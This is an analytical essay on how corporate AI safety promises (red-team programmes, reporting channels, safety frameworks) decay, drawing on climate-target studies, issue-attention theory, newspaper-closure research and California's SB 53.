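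Loss of interest was not why the bounty closed. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, but money can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise.

When curl ended the bounty, it moved its reporting to GitHub, but it found the system unsuitable and returned to its old platform, HackerOne, in March without the rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the junk had gone and that the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which, combined with the higher share, implies at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with. Ending the payments may have removed some of the junk, but almost every report still involved AI, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

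Good reports took more work than bad ones because someone had to fix the flaws. By May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July and that its security email address would be a "dead end".

Anyone who missed the announcement and wrote to that address would have got no reply, just as if the inbox had been abandoned. But the team reopened on the date it had given. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) described the break as a relief for the maintainers, with no emergencies and one stray report, which Stenberg ignored. The channel was clearly working again by October, when, according to Stenberg (2026), curl was about to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release and had brought the release date forward because of a report about a serious flaw.

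AI companies have less excuse for being overwhelmed than curl does, because they can hire people and curl mostly can't. Still, SecurityWeek reported that even Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. If an AI company's channel became overloaded and the company said nothing, outsiders would probably mistake the overload for neglect and call for more publicity, which might revive a neglected channel but would bring an overloaded one even more reports.

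## What happened to other corporate pledges over time?

Most AI safety promises are less than four years old, so older pledges in other industries are the best guide to how well such promises last. Climate targets have the fullest record because thousands of companies have set them and many deadlines have passed. In a study of more than a thousand companies with targets for 2020, about six in ten met them, and three in ten stopped reporting on them without giving a result.

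### Targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, used data from CDP, an organisation that surveys companies about their environmental impact. To leave out minor goals, they kept only targets that covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it buys. The target year also had to be more than three years after the base year, against which the company measures its progress.

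| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Companies were more than three times as likely to stop reporting on a target as to report that they had missed it. In the energy sector, only two companies reported a missed target, but about 39% stopped reporting on their targets, the highest share of any industry.

A target counted as disappeared if the company last reported on it before the 2021 survey and hadn't yet met it. For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report its progress for two years and leave it out from 2019 onwards. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, because a merger or another outside event probably explained their silence.

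Some of these companies had set a new target and others had given up. *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of each. Hyundai Motor revised its target to match government goals and the Paris climate agreement, with new deadlines of 2030 and 2050. Finnair had promised to improve its emissions intensity (emissions relative to activity, such as the amount of flying) by 17% between 2013 and 2020. By 2019 it was 54% of the way there, and it never reported the result for 2020.

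Finnair did warn in its 2019 sustainability report that it would probably miss the target. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, it also set two new goals, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, which means cutting emissions and removing as much carbon from the air as it still emits. So a company can abandon a target and set a more ambitious one at the same time. This is attractive to a company that is behind, because nobody can check the new target for years.

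Companies that drop a target often keep publishing their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could estimate whether some of them would have met it. They checked only targets to cut total emissions, because they didn't have the output figures needed to check intensity targets. They found that 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. Columbia News Service reported that the calculation covered 117 companies, a little over a third of the 320. Among companies that did report a result, about 12% missed their targets.

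If the 63% held for all 320, about 200 more companies would have missed their targets, and the overall failure rate would be 28% instead of 8.5%. This is only a rough estimate. Intensity targets may be easier to meet, because a growing company can improve its intensity while its total emissions rise.

The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. Companies whose targets disappeared had been more likely to fall behind in earlier years, but on average they cut their emissions about as much as companies that met their targets. That average probably includes both companies that moved on to harder targets and companies that gave up.

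Even the companies that told CDP they had failed were often less open elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Only 26 of those acknowledged the failure, and 16 of the 26 did so plainly.

### Is 31% too high or too low?

CDP's records are incomplete, which could make the figure too high. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) compared them with a new Harvard database they built from the public documents of nearly 3,000 US-listed companies. Of the companies with a target in 2023, 58% appeared only in the Harvard data. Some companies had switched from reporting through CDP to reporting in their own publications, so a target that disappeared from CDP may have remained on the company's website. This is probably a smaller problem for the 2020 targets, because CDP covered a much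 larger share of companies in the early 2010s.

The way Jiang and colleagues classified companies could make the figure too low. A company with several targets counted as disappeared only if it hadn't met or missed any of the others. If it met one and quietly dropped another, it counted as a success. Columbia News Service reported that the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared, so outsiders can't check how many of the 320 had simply updated their targets.

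The count of 633 successes also relies on companies' own reports. Aldy and colleagues point out that a company's emissions can fall because it sold a division or the local electricity grid became cleaner. A company can therefore meet its target without doing much to reach it.

### From 31% to an annual rate

It's hard to compare a five- or ten-year total with AI promises of different ages, so an annual rate is more useful. Suppose that every target was public for five years, and that each remaining target had the same chance, *r*, of disappearing in any year. The share that survives all five years is then (1 − *r*)⁵, which has to equal the 69.3% of companies whose targets didn't disappear:

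(1 − *r*)⁵ = 0.693, so *r* = 1 − 0.693^(1/5) ≈ 0.07

That is about 7% of the remaining targets each year. Dividing 30.7% by five gives 6.1%, which is slightly too low because fewer targets remain each year.

The five years are an assumption, not a figure from the study, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Assumed years in public | Annual rate, all disappearances | Annual rate, counting only the 63% that would have missed |
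|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column is a rough attempt to exclude companies that were on course when they updated their targets. It applies the 63% to all 320 companies, although the researchers could calculate that figure for only 117.

The number of years between a target's base year and its deadline is a poor measure of how long the target was public. Finnair measured its progress from 2013 but announced its target in 2017, so the public could follow the target for only three years.

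The calculation also applies the same risk to all remaining targets, including any that were met early. BMW, for example, met its 2020 target in 2017, according to the earlier version of the paper. A company that has already succeeded has little reason to hide the result, so the risk for unmet targets must be higher than the average.

The risk also probably varies from year to year, since companies learn more about whether they will succeed as the deadline approaches. If the rate were constant over five years, about 17% of disappearances would fall in the final year, close to the 15% that fell in 2020. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show when the other 85% happened.

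Even a rough rate helps in judging what the AI trackers can detect. The last two editions of the AI Safety Index are seven months apart. At 7% a year, only about 4% of promises would disappear in that time. If eight companies all made the same promise, there would be about a 70% chance that none of them would drop it in those seven months. A tracker could therefore find no disappearances for a year or two even if nearly a third of the promises would disappear within five years.

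### How companies word a retreat

Many companies weaken a target without dropping it. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes six changes that the Net Zero Tracker found. The tracker is a research project that follows the climate targets of more than 4,000 governments and companies.

| Company | Change | Where the company disclosed it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Cut its 2030 target for carbon intensity from 20% to 15–20% and dropped its 45% target for 2035 | Small print on page 49 of a sustainability report | Showed the old targets for comparison |
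| UBS | Delayed a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a sustainability report | "Replaced" |
| Wells Fargo | Dropped targets for emissions across its full value chain | A dropdown menu on its website | "Discontinued", "adjusting" |
| HSBC | Replaced its 2030 net zero target for its own business and supply chain with a 40% cut, and moved net zero to 2050 | An updated web page | "Revisited" |
| Volvo | Lowered its 2030 target from a 75% cut to 65–75% | A press release | "Adjustment" |
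| Tractor Supply | Dropped all its climate targets | The last item in a five-point list, which a news report carried | "Withdraw" |

None of these changes was strictly silent, because each company disclosed its change somewhere. But apart from Volvo's, most would have been hard to find without already knowing what to look for. Anthropic did something similar with its promise to define ASL-4, recording the decision in a changelog but announcing "minor updates".

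Shell and Volvo both replaced a single target with a range that had the old target at the top. This makes the change look smaller than it is, because a company that promises a cut of 65–75% has only committed to 65%.

Tatlow rightly objects to neutral words such as "replaced" and "revisited", but where a company discloses the change seems to matter more. Wells Fargo's word, "discontinued", is reasonably clear, but readers see it only if they open the right menu. Shell's change was hard to find, but the company printed the old targets next to the new ones, so readers who reached page 49 could see exactly what it had given up.

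Tatlow chose these cases to illustrate common tactics, so they can't show how many companies use those tactics. The Harvard database better shows how often companies change their targets. Salvador (2026), in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, reported that 83% of companies with an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target, 15% raised it and 44% left it at the same level. Companies that kept the same level may still have changed the deadline or which emissions the target covers.

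It is therefore normal for companies to revise their climate targets, and nearly three times as many revisions lower a target as raise one. However, these are shares of revisions, not companies, so a company that changes its target every year is counted several times.

### Evidence that most pledges survive

Other surveys are much more encouraging. Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, concluded that rollbacks "remain the exception". They counted 1,245 large listed companies with net zero targets, up from 417 in December 2020, though some of the growth came from better data collection. They also cited a PwC review in which nearly 85% of companies had maintained or strengthened their climate targets.

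The total had barely changed a year later, despite growing political hostility to climate policy in the United States. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counted 1,246 companies. About 92% of the governments and companies in its database kept the same or a similar target status. Among companies with net zero targets, the share with a plan for reaching them rose from 69% to 78%.

The largest US companies have also continued to report publicly. Tonello's *Emission Impossible* (2026) found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, although many of those targets were at risk. *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (Sustainability Online, 2026) found that leading companies were still publishing their sustainability reports.

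These results conflict less with the 31% than they appear to, because the 92% covers only one year. If 8% of the remaining companies and governments changed status each year, about a third would have changed after five years, though some of those would be adopting a target for the first time.

The surveys also mostly record whether a target exists. HSBC, for example, still has a net zero target after moving the date back by twenty years. A closer look by the Net Zero Tracker at the world's 50 largest listed companies found that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes had come since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

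New promises can also hide the loss of old ones. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, reports that the number of companies with approved near-term targets grew by 40% in 2025, from 6,954 to 9,764 (SBTi, 2026). This is good evidence that companies still want to make such promises, but it doesn't show what happened to earlier ones.

Straub and colleagues gave a clear example from the food and agriculture industry. They counted the climate targets of the 30 largest companies in January 2025 and again in July. The total rose slightly, from 104 to 106, but the targets themselves had changed a good deal:

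| Target year | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2029 | 0 | 10 |
| 2030–2034 | 6 | 10 |
| 2040–2044 | 8 | 2 |
| 2050 | 15 | 3 |

In six months, these companies dropped at least 25 targets, nearly a quarter of their original total. Twenty of the 25 had deadlines before 2035, while most of the new targets were for 2040 or later. The researchers could also no longer find the net zero commitments of Starbucks and Olam, an agricultural trading company.

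Straub and colleagues suggest that some companies may have been replacing headline pledges that weren't credible with timelines they could meet. That is plausible, and several of the new targets were more detailed than the old ones. But managers risk much less by setting a target for 2050 than one for 2027, because most of them will have retired by the time anyone can tell whether the company met the 2050 target.

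A company might also continue its climate work but stop talking about it, which some analysts call "greenhushing". If this were common, counts of vanished pledges would exaggerate how much companies had given up, but the evidence for it is thin. Straub and colleagues mention the idea but also cite 2024 research by the NewClimate Institute, one of the groups behind the tracker, which found no sign that greenhushing was widespread among the companies it studied. Those companies were instead replacing vague claims of carbon neutrality with clearer targets, which is another way a claim can vanish from a website without the company abandoning its climate work.

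### Two pledges with outside monitors

Garment brands largely kept a promise to make factories in Bangladesh safer. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands including H&M and Inditex, which owns Zara, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to require their suppliers to accept inspections and make repairs, and to stop buying from factories that refused.

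The Accord had its own inspectorate, independent of the brands and factory owners. Its engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings for each. By the inspectorate's count, factories had fixed more than 80% of the original hazards when the first agreement ended in 2018, and over 90% by 2020. Many repairs finished late, but the work continued for years after news coverage of the disaster faded. In 2020, a Bangladeshi body run jointly by brands, unions and manufacturers took over the inspections.

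In 2010, the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of several hundred retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. The companies missed the goal, and in 2020 the forum started a smaller coalition on forests.

The deforestation pledge also had outside monitors. Since 2014, the environmental nonprofit Global Canopy has published Forest 500, a regular assessment of companies with a large influence on tropical forests. These assessments covered more than half the life of the pledge, but they weren't enough to make companies keep it.

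The two monitors had very different powers. The Accord's engineers could enter a factory, tell the owner what to repair and, if the owner refused, cause the factory to lose orders from every brand that had signed. The unions could also take a brand to arbitration, and did so twice. Global Canopy could read what companies published and score it. AI trackers such as the AI Safety Index have much the same powers as Global Canopy.

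Better monitoring might explain the difference, but so might the kind of work each pledge required. A factory needs a finite list of repairs, such as fire doors and stronger columns, and an engineer can confirm that each one is complete. Deforestation happens on many thousands of farms, often several suppliers away from the company that made the promise. Some AI safety mechanisms are more like the factory repairs, since an auditor could check whether staff answered a particular flaw report. Red-teaming is less like them because it is never finished.

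### How far the comparison extends to AI

A statement counts as a measurable target in the Harvard database only if it is forward-looking and specifies the type of target, a figure and a target year. Few AI safety promises would qualify. OpenAI's loosely defined compute pledge, 20% over four years, comes closest. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline but no figure, xAI's rule on dishonest models had a figure but no deadline, and the White House promises on red-teaming and public reports have neither.

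When a pledge has no end date, researchers have no set year in which to count how many companies kept it. Jiang and colleagues knew to look at the 2021 survey because the pledges they studied had end dates. Pledges about model cards and red-teaming can at least be checked at each new release, but pledges about reporting channels have no such checkpoint.

Because the companies kept reporting their emissions, Jiang and colleagues could estimate that 63% of the vanished targets would have failed. An AI company that stops talking about its red-team programme or reporting channel usually leaves no such figures, so it is harder to judge whether the company kept its pledge.

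The ways companies retreat from climate pledges are a much better guide to how AI companies may retreat from theirs. Climate targets often disappear before the company admits to missing them, so an AI company's silence about a promise is reason for suspicion even if the company hasn't admitted failure. Companies also attach similar conditions to promises in both fields. Aldy and colleagues quote the US power company Constellation Energy, which promised carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". Clauses that let AI developers lower their safeguards if a competitor does so have much the same effect, because they make keeping the promise depend on what others do.

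AI companies could also favor distant targets, as the food companies did, by replacing duties that apply to the next model with larger ambitions for some future one. A tracker would reveal this only if it recorded when each promise falls due.

The 7% is a weak guide to AI. It comes from more than a thousand companies in many industries, whereas only twenty had signed the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025, so a few decisions could change the AI rate completely. AI companies also revise their policies much faster than most companies revise climate targets. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its safety framework in five months. A reasonable first guess is that between 4% and 12% of published AI safety promises will disappear from public view each year. Climate targets don't provide even a rough rate for mechanisms that stay on the website but stop working.

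## Does fading attention cause decay?

Fading attention probably causes some decay, because a company has less reason to pay for a safety mechanism when nobody would notice it lapse. But it is a poor explanation for the biggest retreats by AI companies so far, some of which drew heavy press coverage, and competition explains them better. Nobody has collected the data that would settle the question for small mechanisms such as inboxes and bug bounties.

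### When upkeep pays

Imagine a company that cares only about money. Each year it can pay a cost, *c*, to keep a mechanism going, or it can let the mechanism lapse and say nothing. If it stays silent, there is a chance, *p*, that somebody notices, and then the bad publicity costs it a loss, *L*. Upkeep pays if:

*c* < *p* × *L*

Suppose a red-team programme costs $2 million a year, and being exposed for dropping it would cost the company $50 million. Keeping the programme saves money only if the chance of exposure is above 4%, because 4% of $50 million is $2 million. Soon after the launch, while reporters are still interested, the chance might be 10%. The expected loss from dropping the programme is then $5 million, so the company keeps it. If the chance later falls to 2%, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the company saves money by dropping the programme.

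The numbers are invented, but the general prediction is that a fall in attention changes the decision only for mechanisms in a middle range of cost. In this example, those are programmes that cost between $1 million and $5 million. A $500,000 programme is still worth keeping at 2%, and a $6 million programme wasn't worth keeping even at 10%. A web page about a programme should outlast the programme itself, because the page costs almost nothing to keep.

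A company can also end a mechanism openly and accept the criticism. Suppose that would cost $4 million:

| Situation | Keep it | End it openly | Let it lapse quietly | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | $2 million | $4 million | $5 million | Keep it |
| 2% chance of exposure | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million | Let it lapse |
| 10% chance, but upkeep now costs $20 million | $20 million | $4 million | $5 million | End it openly |

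In practice, openly ending a safety mechanism would also get easier as public interest faded. The last row still matters for AI because a safety rule that delays a launch can suddenly become very expensive. A company under close scrutiny might then publicly drop the rule even though attention had not faded.

The model leaves out several things that keep safety mechanisms in place. Some staff care about the work and would do it even if no outsider knew. Others run a test because it has always been on the launch checklist. A bug bounty can also pay for itself by finding flaws that would have cost more later.

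It also assumes that somebody weighs the costs every year, but often nobody does. A mechanism can stop because the one person who reads the safety inbox changes jobs and the manager doesn't hire a replacement, without anyone having decided to save money.

### What the original theories predicted

The best-known account of fading attention is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes a cycle with five stages. At first, only experts worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

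Downs argued that the programmes and organisations people create at the peak of public attention "almost always persist", and often have some effect after the public has moved on. One of his examples was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 to fight poverty. It survived the Nixon administration's attempt to dismantle it in 1973. The Reagan administration abolished it in 1981, but most of its programmes continued in another department.

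Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the theory on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In five areas with a peak in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The government also replaced organisations more often than it left them untouched. In commerce, for example, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s.

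This evidence is only modestly reassuring about AI safety, because federal agencies are backed by laws and budgets, while a company can dissolve a team quickly. Also, Peters and Hogwood counted reorganisations, which don't show whether an agency was doing its job.

A different theory explains how a mechanism can exist on paper without working. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt policies and departments because society expects them to. The formal structure earns trust, but following it strictly can interfere with daily work, so organisations let their practice differ from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. One of their examples was hospitals, which they said try to ignore information on cure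 rates.

An AI company could similarly publish a safety framework because serious developers have one, then count its red-team exercises rather than the faults it fixed. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organizations often acted in good faith, and that committed staff kept things running "backstage" by ignoring the official procedures.

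Decoupling doesn't require attention to fade, because the gap can be there on the first day.

### The reward for announcing and the penalty for failing

Climate targets are a direct way to see whether anyone notices when a company breaks a promise. In a study of targets for 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that nearly a third disappeared. They also measured what companies gained by announcing their targets and what they lost by missing them.

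The press covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results, and 48 of those results were successes. After announcing a target, companies got more favourable media coverage of their environmental record and better environmental scores from two rating agencies. Their share prices didn't react measurably.

The study found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders when companies missed their targets. The one exception was that one agency gave lower scores to companies that missed unambitious targets. Only 88 companies in the study missed their targets, so it could have missed a small penalty, but it found no large, general one.

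Only three of those 88 failures, or 3.4%, got press coverage. If a company's chance of exposure were that low, upkeep would save it money only if the loss from exposure were at least 29 times the yearly cost. In the $50 million example, the expected loss would be $1.7 million, which is less than the programme's $2 million cost.

Exposure can still hurt companies. The three companies were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and the first two had their failures mentioned in headlines. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2% worse. Shareholders of both companies filed environmental proposals the next year. These two cases are weak evidence, since other news could have moved either share price, but they suggest that companies escape punishment mainly because nobody notices their failures.

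All three companies had plainly admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Sixteen companies did this, so about one in five of them got press coverage, compared with none of the other 72. The researchers also found no coverage of the 320 disappearances. A company can therefore lower its chance of exposure by keeping quiet, whereas the simple model treats that chance as fixed.

More media attention did go with fewer disappearances, but the difference was tiny. Jiang and colleagues split companies by how much coverage they got on greenhouse gas issues:

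| Coverage | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 58.0% | 10.4% | 31.6% |
| Above the median | 63.5% | 6.9% | 29.6% |

If coverage made no difference, a gap in disappearances at least this large would still appear about half the time. The gap in failures is more convincing, though it could also be due to chance.

Neither gap shows that coverage causes companies to meet their targets. Large companies attract more reporters and can also afford more staff to work on emissions. Success may also have caused some of the coverage, since companies that are doing well have reason to seek publicity, and all twelve that issued a press release about meeting their target got coverage.

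### What happens when reporters leave

Studies of local newspaper closures come much closer to showing cause and effect. Newspapers usually close for reasons that have little to do with how a nearby factory behaves, so researchers can compare places that lost a paper with places that didn't.

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) covers 26,450 violations of federal rules at facilities owned by US-listed companies. In the three years after a local paper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the offences became more serious, though the averages alone can't prove it.

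Individuals also seem to respond to fading attention. *When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) followed about 950,000 US financial advisers through 247 newspaper closures. After a closure, advisers in the affected counties became about 19% more likely to commit misconduct, relative to the average rate. The researchers also found evidence that misconduct itself had increased, not just its detection. Advisers who misbehaved became less likely to lose their jobs over it, so the closures seem to have reduced the penalty as well as the chance of exposure.

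Publicity can improve compliance with safety rules. In 2009, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about serious violations, but only when the fine passed a cutoff. Whether a fine falls just above or just below a cutoff is close to random. Johnson (2020) used this in *Regulation by Shaming* to estimate that one press release improved compliance at other facilities as much as 210 extra inspections would. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), violations fell by 73% at other companies within about three miles.

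That effect is very large, but it appeared only where unions were strong, probably because workers could use the bad press to make demands and unions gave them the power to insist. Attention to AI companies may likewise do little unless customers, employees or regulators can act on it. When an AI company gets a bad grade in a safety index, there is no obvious equivalent of a union to press for changes.

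All three studies also concern conduct that was already against the rules. A company that lets a voluntary red-team programme lapse usually risks only embarrassment. Attention might therefore matter more for AI promises, because it is the only pressure on the company, or less, because it can't lead to a fine. Apart from the press releases, the effects were fairly modest. Most advisers behaved as before even after a local paper closed completely, which is consistent with the model if few of them had been close to the point where misconduct becomes worthwhile.

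### Rival causes in AI

At least five other things could make an AI company's safety mechanisms weaken or vanish, and each should leave a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | How it works | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | A lapse is less likely to become public | Quiet lapses some time after coverage drops |
| Competition | Safety rules cost more because they delay launches | The most expensive promises weaken first |
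| Change of government | Companies have less reason to fear regulation | Several companies in one country retreat at once |
| Staff departures | Nobody is left to do the work | One mechanism stops soon after particular people leave |
| Product turnover | Every new model needs new tests | Late or thin tests for the newest models |
| Replacement | The company adopts a better rule | A new mechanism does the old one's job |

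Competition is the explanation with the strongest evidence for why safety frameworks decay. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

Companies' own explanations deserve some suspicion, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting neglect. But Anthropic's actions fit the explanation. It kept the safeguards it could maintain while staying competitive and gave up the promise that could have made it fall behind. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, Axios reported in July 2026. Competition is a much weaker explanation for a neglected inbox, because checking one costs little and delays no launch.

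Politics changed at about the same time. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led that work, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that voluntary policies could have become a minimum standard for regulation if political will had been strong, but might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. Weak political will is different from fading public attention, though the two are easy to confuse. Voters can be worried about AI while their government has no interest in regulating it. The new government can't explain everything either, since Anthropic had added its escape clause about competitors in October 2024, the month before the presidential election.

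Staff departures probably matter most for mechanisms that depend on a few committed people, as the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests. Most of the insiders traced the team's worsening chip shortage to the board crisis of November 2023, when the public was watching OpenAI closely, so a lack of attention is an unlikely cause. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment would help regardless of public attention, provided somebody checked that Anthropic kept it.

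New model releases can make a safety mechanism less useful even when nobody neglects it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Frequent releases also make it harder to keep up with model cards. A company that doubles its number of releases roughly doubles the work of writing them, and may fall behind with the same staff even if it is just as committed.

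The most innocent explanation for a safety mechanism's disappearance is that the company deliberately replaced it, and sometimes that is correct. Anthropic replaced its old rules with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it promises to grade itself on. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method, probably automated, that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. If Anthropic succeeded and then closed the bounty, someone tracking safety mechanisms might record it as a loss even though the company had become better at finding flaws.

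But a new mechanism replaces an old one only if it does the same job. The risk reports give outsiders more information than before, including about some models Anthropic uses only internally. They don't stop a launch, which is what the pause pledge was supposed to do, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as nonbinding. So Anthropic replaced part of the old policy and gave up another part.

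### Retreating in front of the press

Fading attention is probably not the main reason for these retreats. If it were, companies would make them when few people were looking. But Anthropic announced the end of its pause pledge in a long post, and an executive discussed it with *Time*. The story was covered widely enough to appear in a computer games magazine. The company must have expected criticism and decided to accept it.

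This fits the last row of the cost table, in which a rule becomes too burdensome and scrutiny makes a quiet lapse risky. Attention may have influenced how Anthropic retreated more than whether it did. An open retreat still has some value because it gives the public a chance to object. Zvi, a critic of the change, also argued that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

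The less conspicuous changes suggest the same thing. Anthropic put its escape clause in a footnote and left it out of the changelog, and OpenAI omitted a reduction in testing from its list of revisions. Both companies may have expected few people to compare the old and new versions line by line. If so, the attention that mattered was close reading of the documents, which can be rare even when a company is in the news every day.

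Selection bias is also a serious problem, because researchers know about the famous retreats from press coverage, while the attention explanation mainly predicts lapses that nobody covers. A list of well-known cases will therefore understate the importance of fading attention. The pause pledge is good evidence that fading attention isn't the only cause, but it does little to explain why a reporting channel might lapse.

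Public interest in AI also hasn't declined steadily since 2023. By July 2026, Axios was suggesting that recent attention to two powerful new models might change companies' safety practices, and the White House accord followed in September. Interest in the 2023 promises could have faded while interest in AI grew, so a researcher who measured attention by counting all news about OpenAI would probably get the wrong answer.

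### What a proper test would compare

A good test would compare companies that lost attention with similar companies that didn't, checking at both whether the same mechanisms worked before and after the loss. The newspaper studies used this method, which economists call difference-in-differences.

Suppose a reporter who followed three companies' bug bounties changes jobs, while other reporters keep following three similar companies. Over the next year, the average time to answer a bug report rises from 10 to 18 days in the first group and from 10 to 13 days in the second. The three-day rise in the second group probably reflects something that affected both groups, such as a flood of AI-written reports. The extra five days in the first group are the estimated effect of lost attention.

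The researcher would also have to record rivals' launches, staff departures, each company's own releases and any replacement mechanisms, because any of these could have affected the first group more. They would need to start measuring before attention fell, and to measure attention to the mechanism itself, such as the number of articles that mention the bounty.

This is difficult to study in AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas Li and colleagues could study hundreds of thousands of advisers. Most shocks also affect all the companies at once. When AI Lab Watch stopped updating in September 2025, for example, it stopped for every company it covered, which left no comparison group. The change of government likewise left no comparison group among American developers.

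An experiment with smaller companies would be more practical. About 170 of the companies that Piao and colleagues examined had a reporting channel. A research group could measure how quickly each one answers reports, publish the results for a randomly chosen half, and measure both halves again a year later. Because publicity would be assigned at random, competition and politics should affect both halves about equally.

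Reply times would be a better outcome to measure than closures. If channels disappeared at 7% a year, the rough rate for climate targets, only about 12 of the 170 would close during the experiment, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The leading developers might respond differently from small firms because they already get far more publicity, but the experiment would at least show whether a company keeps replying to messages when it knows that someone is tracking its replies.

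## Does a legal duty keep a mechanism in place?

A legal duty is probably better at preserving safety documents than at preserving the work behind them. California and the European Union now require the leading AI developers to maintain safety frameworks, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws make it riskier for a company to change a policy silently. But a company can still weaken its policy openly, and in other fields many organisations have ignored reporting duties that nobody enforced.

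### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty to "comply with" the framework lets the state enforce a policy that the company wrote for itself.

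California's law also requires a company to review its framework at least once a year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In effect, companies can revise their frameworks as long as they do so openly. Anthropic's unannounced competitor clause of October 2024 would probably have needed a published justification under this rule.

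However, DLA Piper pointed out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so the company is the first to judge whether a change counts as one. Anthropic described its March 2025 changes as "minor updates", although they included dropping a promise. The law also doesn't require a company's justification for a change to be a good one. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, with a long explanation, which is what the law requires.

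Model cards have a legal counterpart too. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest companies must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part. Publishing a card weeks after the model could now break the law. The report must also give people a way to contact the company, but that provision does not require anyone to answer.

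SB 53 does much more for internal reporting channels. A large developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. The monthly update is the law's best protection against decay, because if the developer stopped checking the reports, an employee who had filed one would notice within a month.

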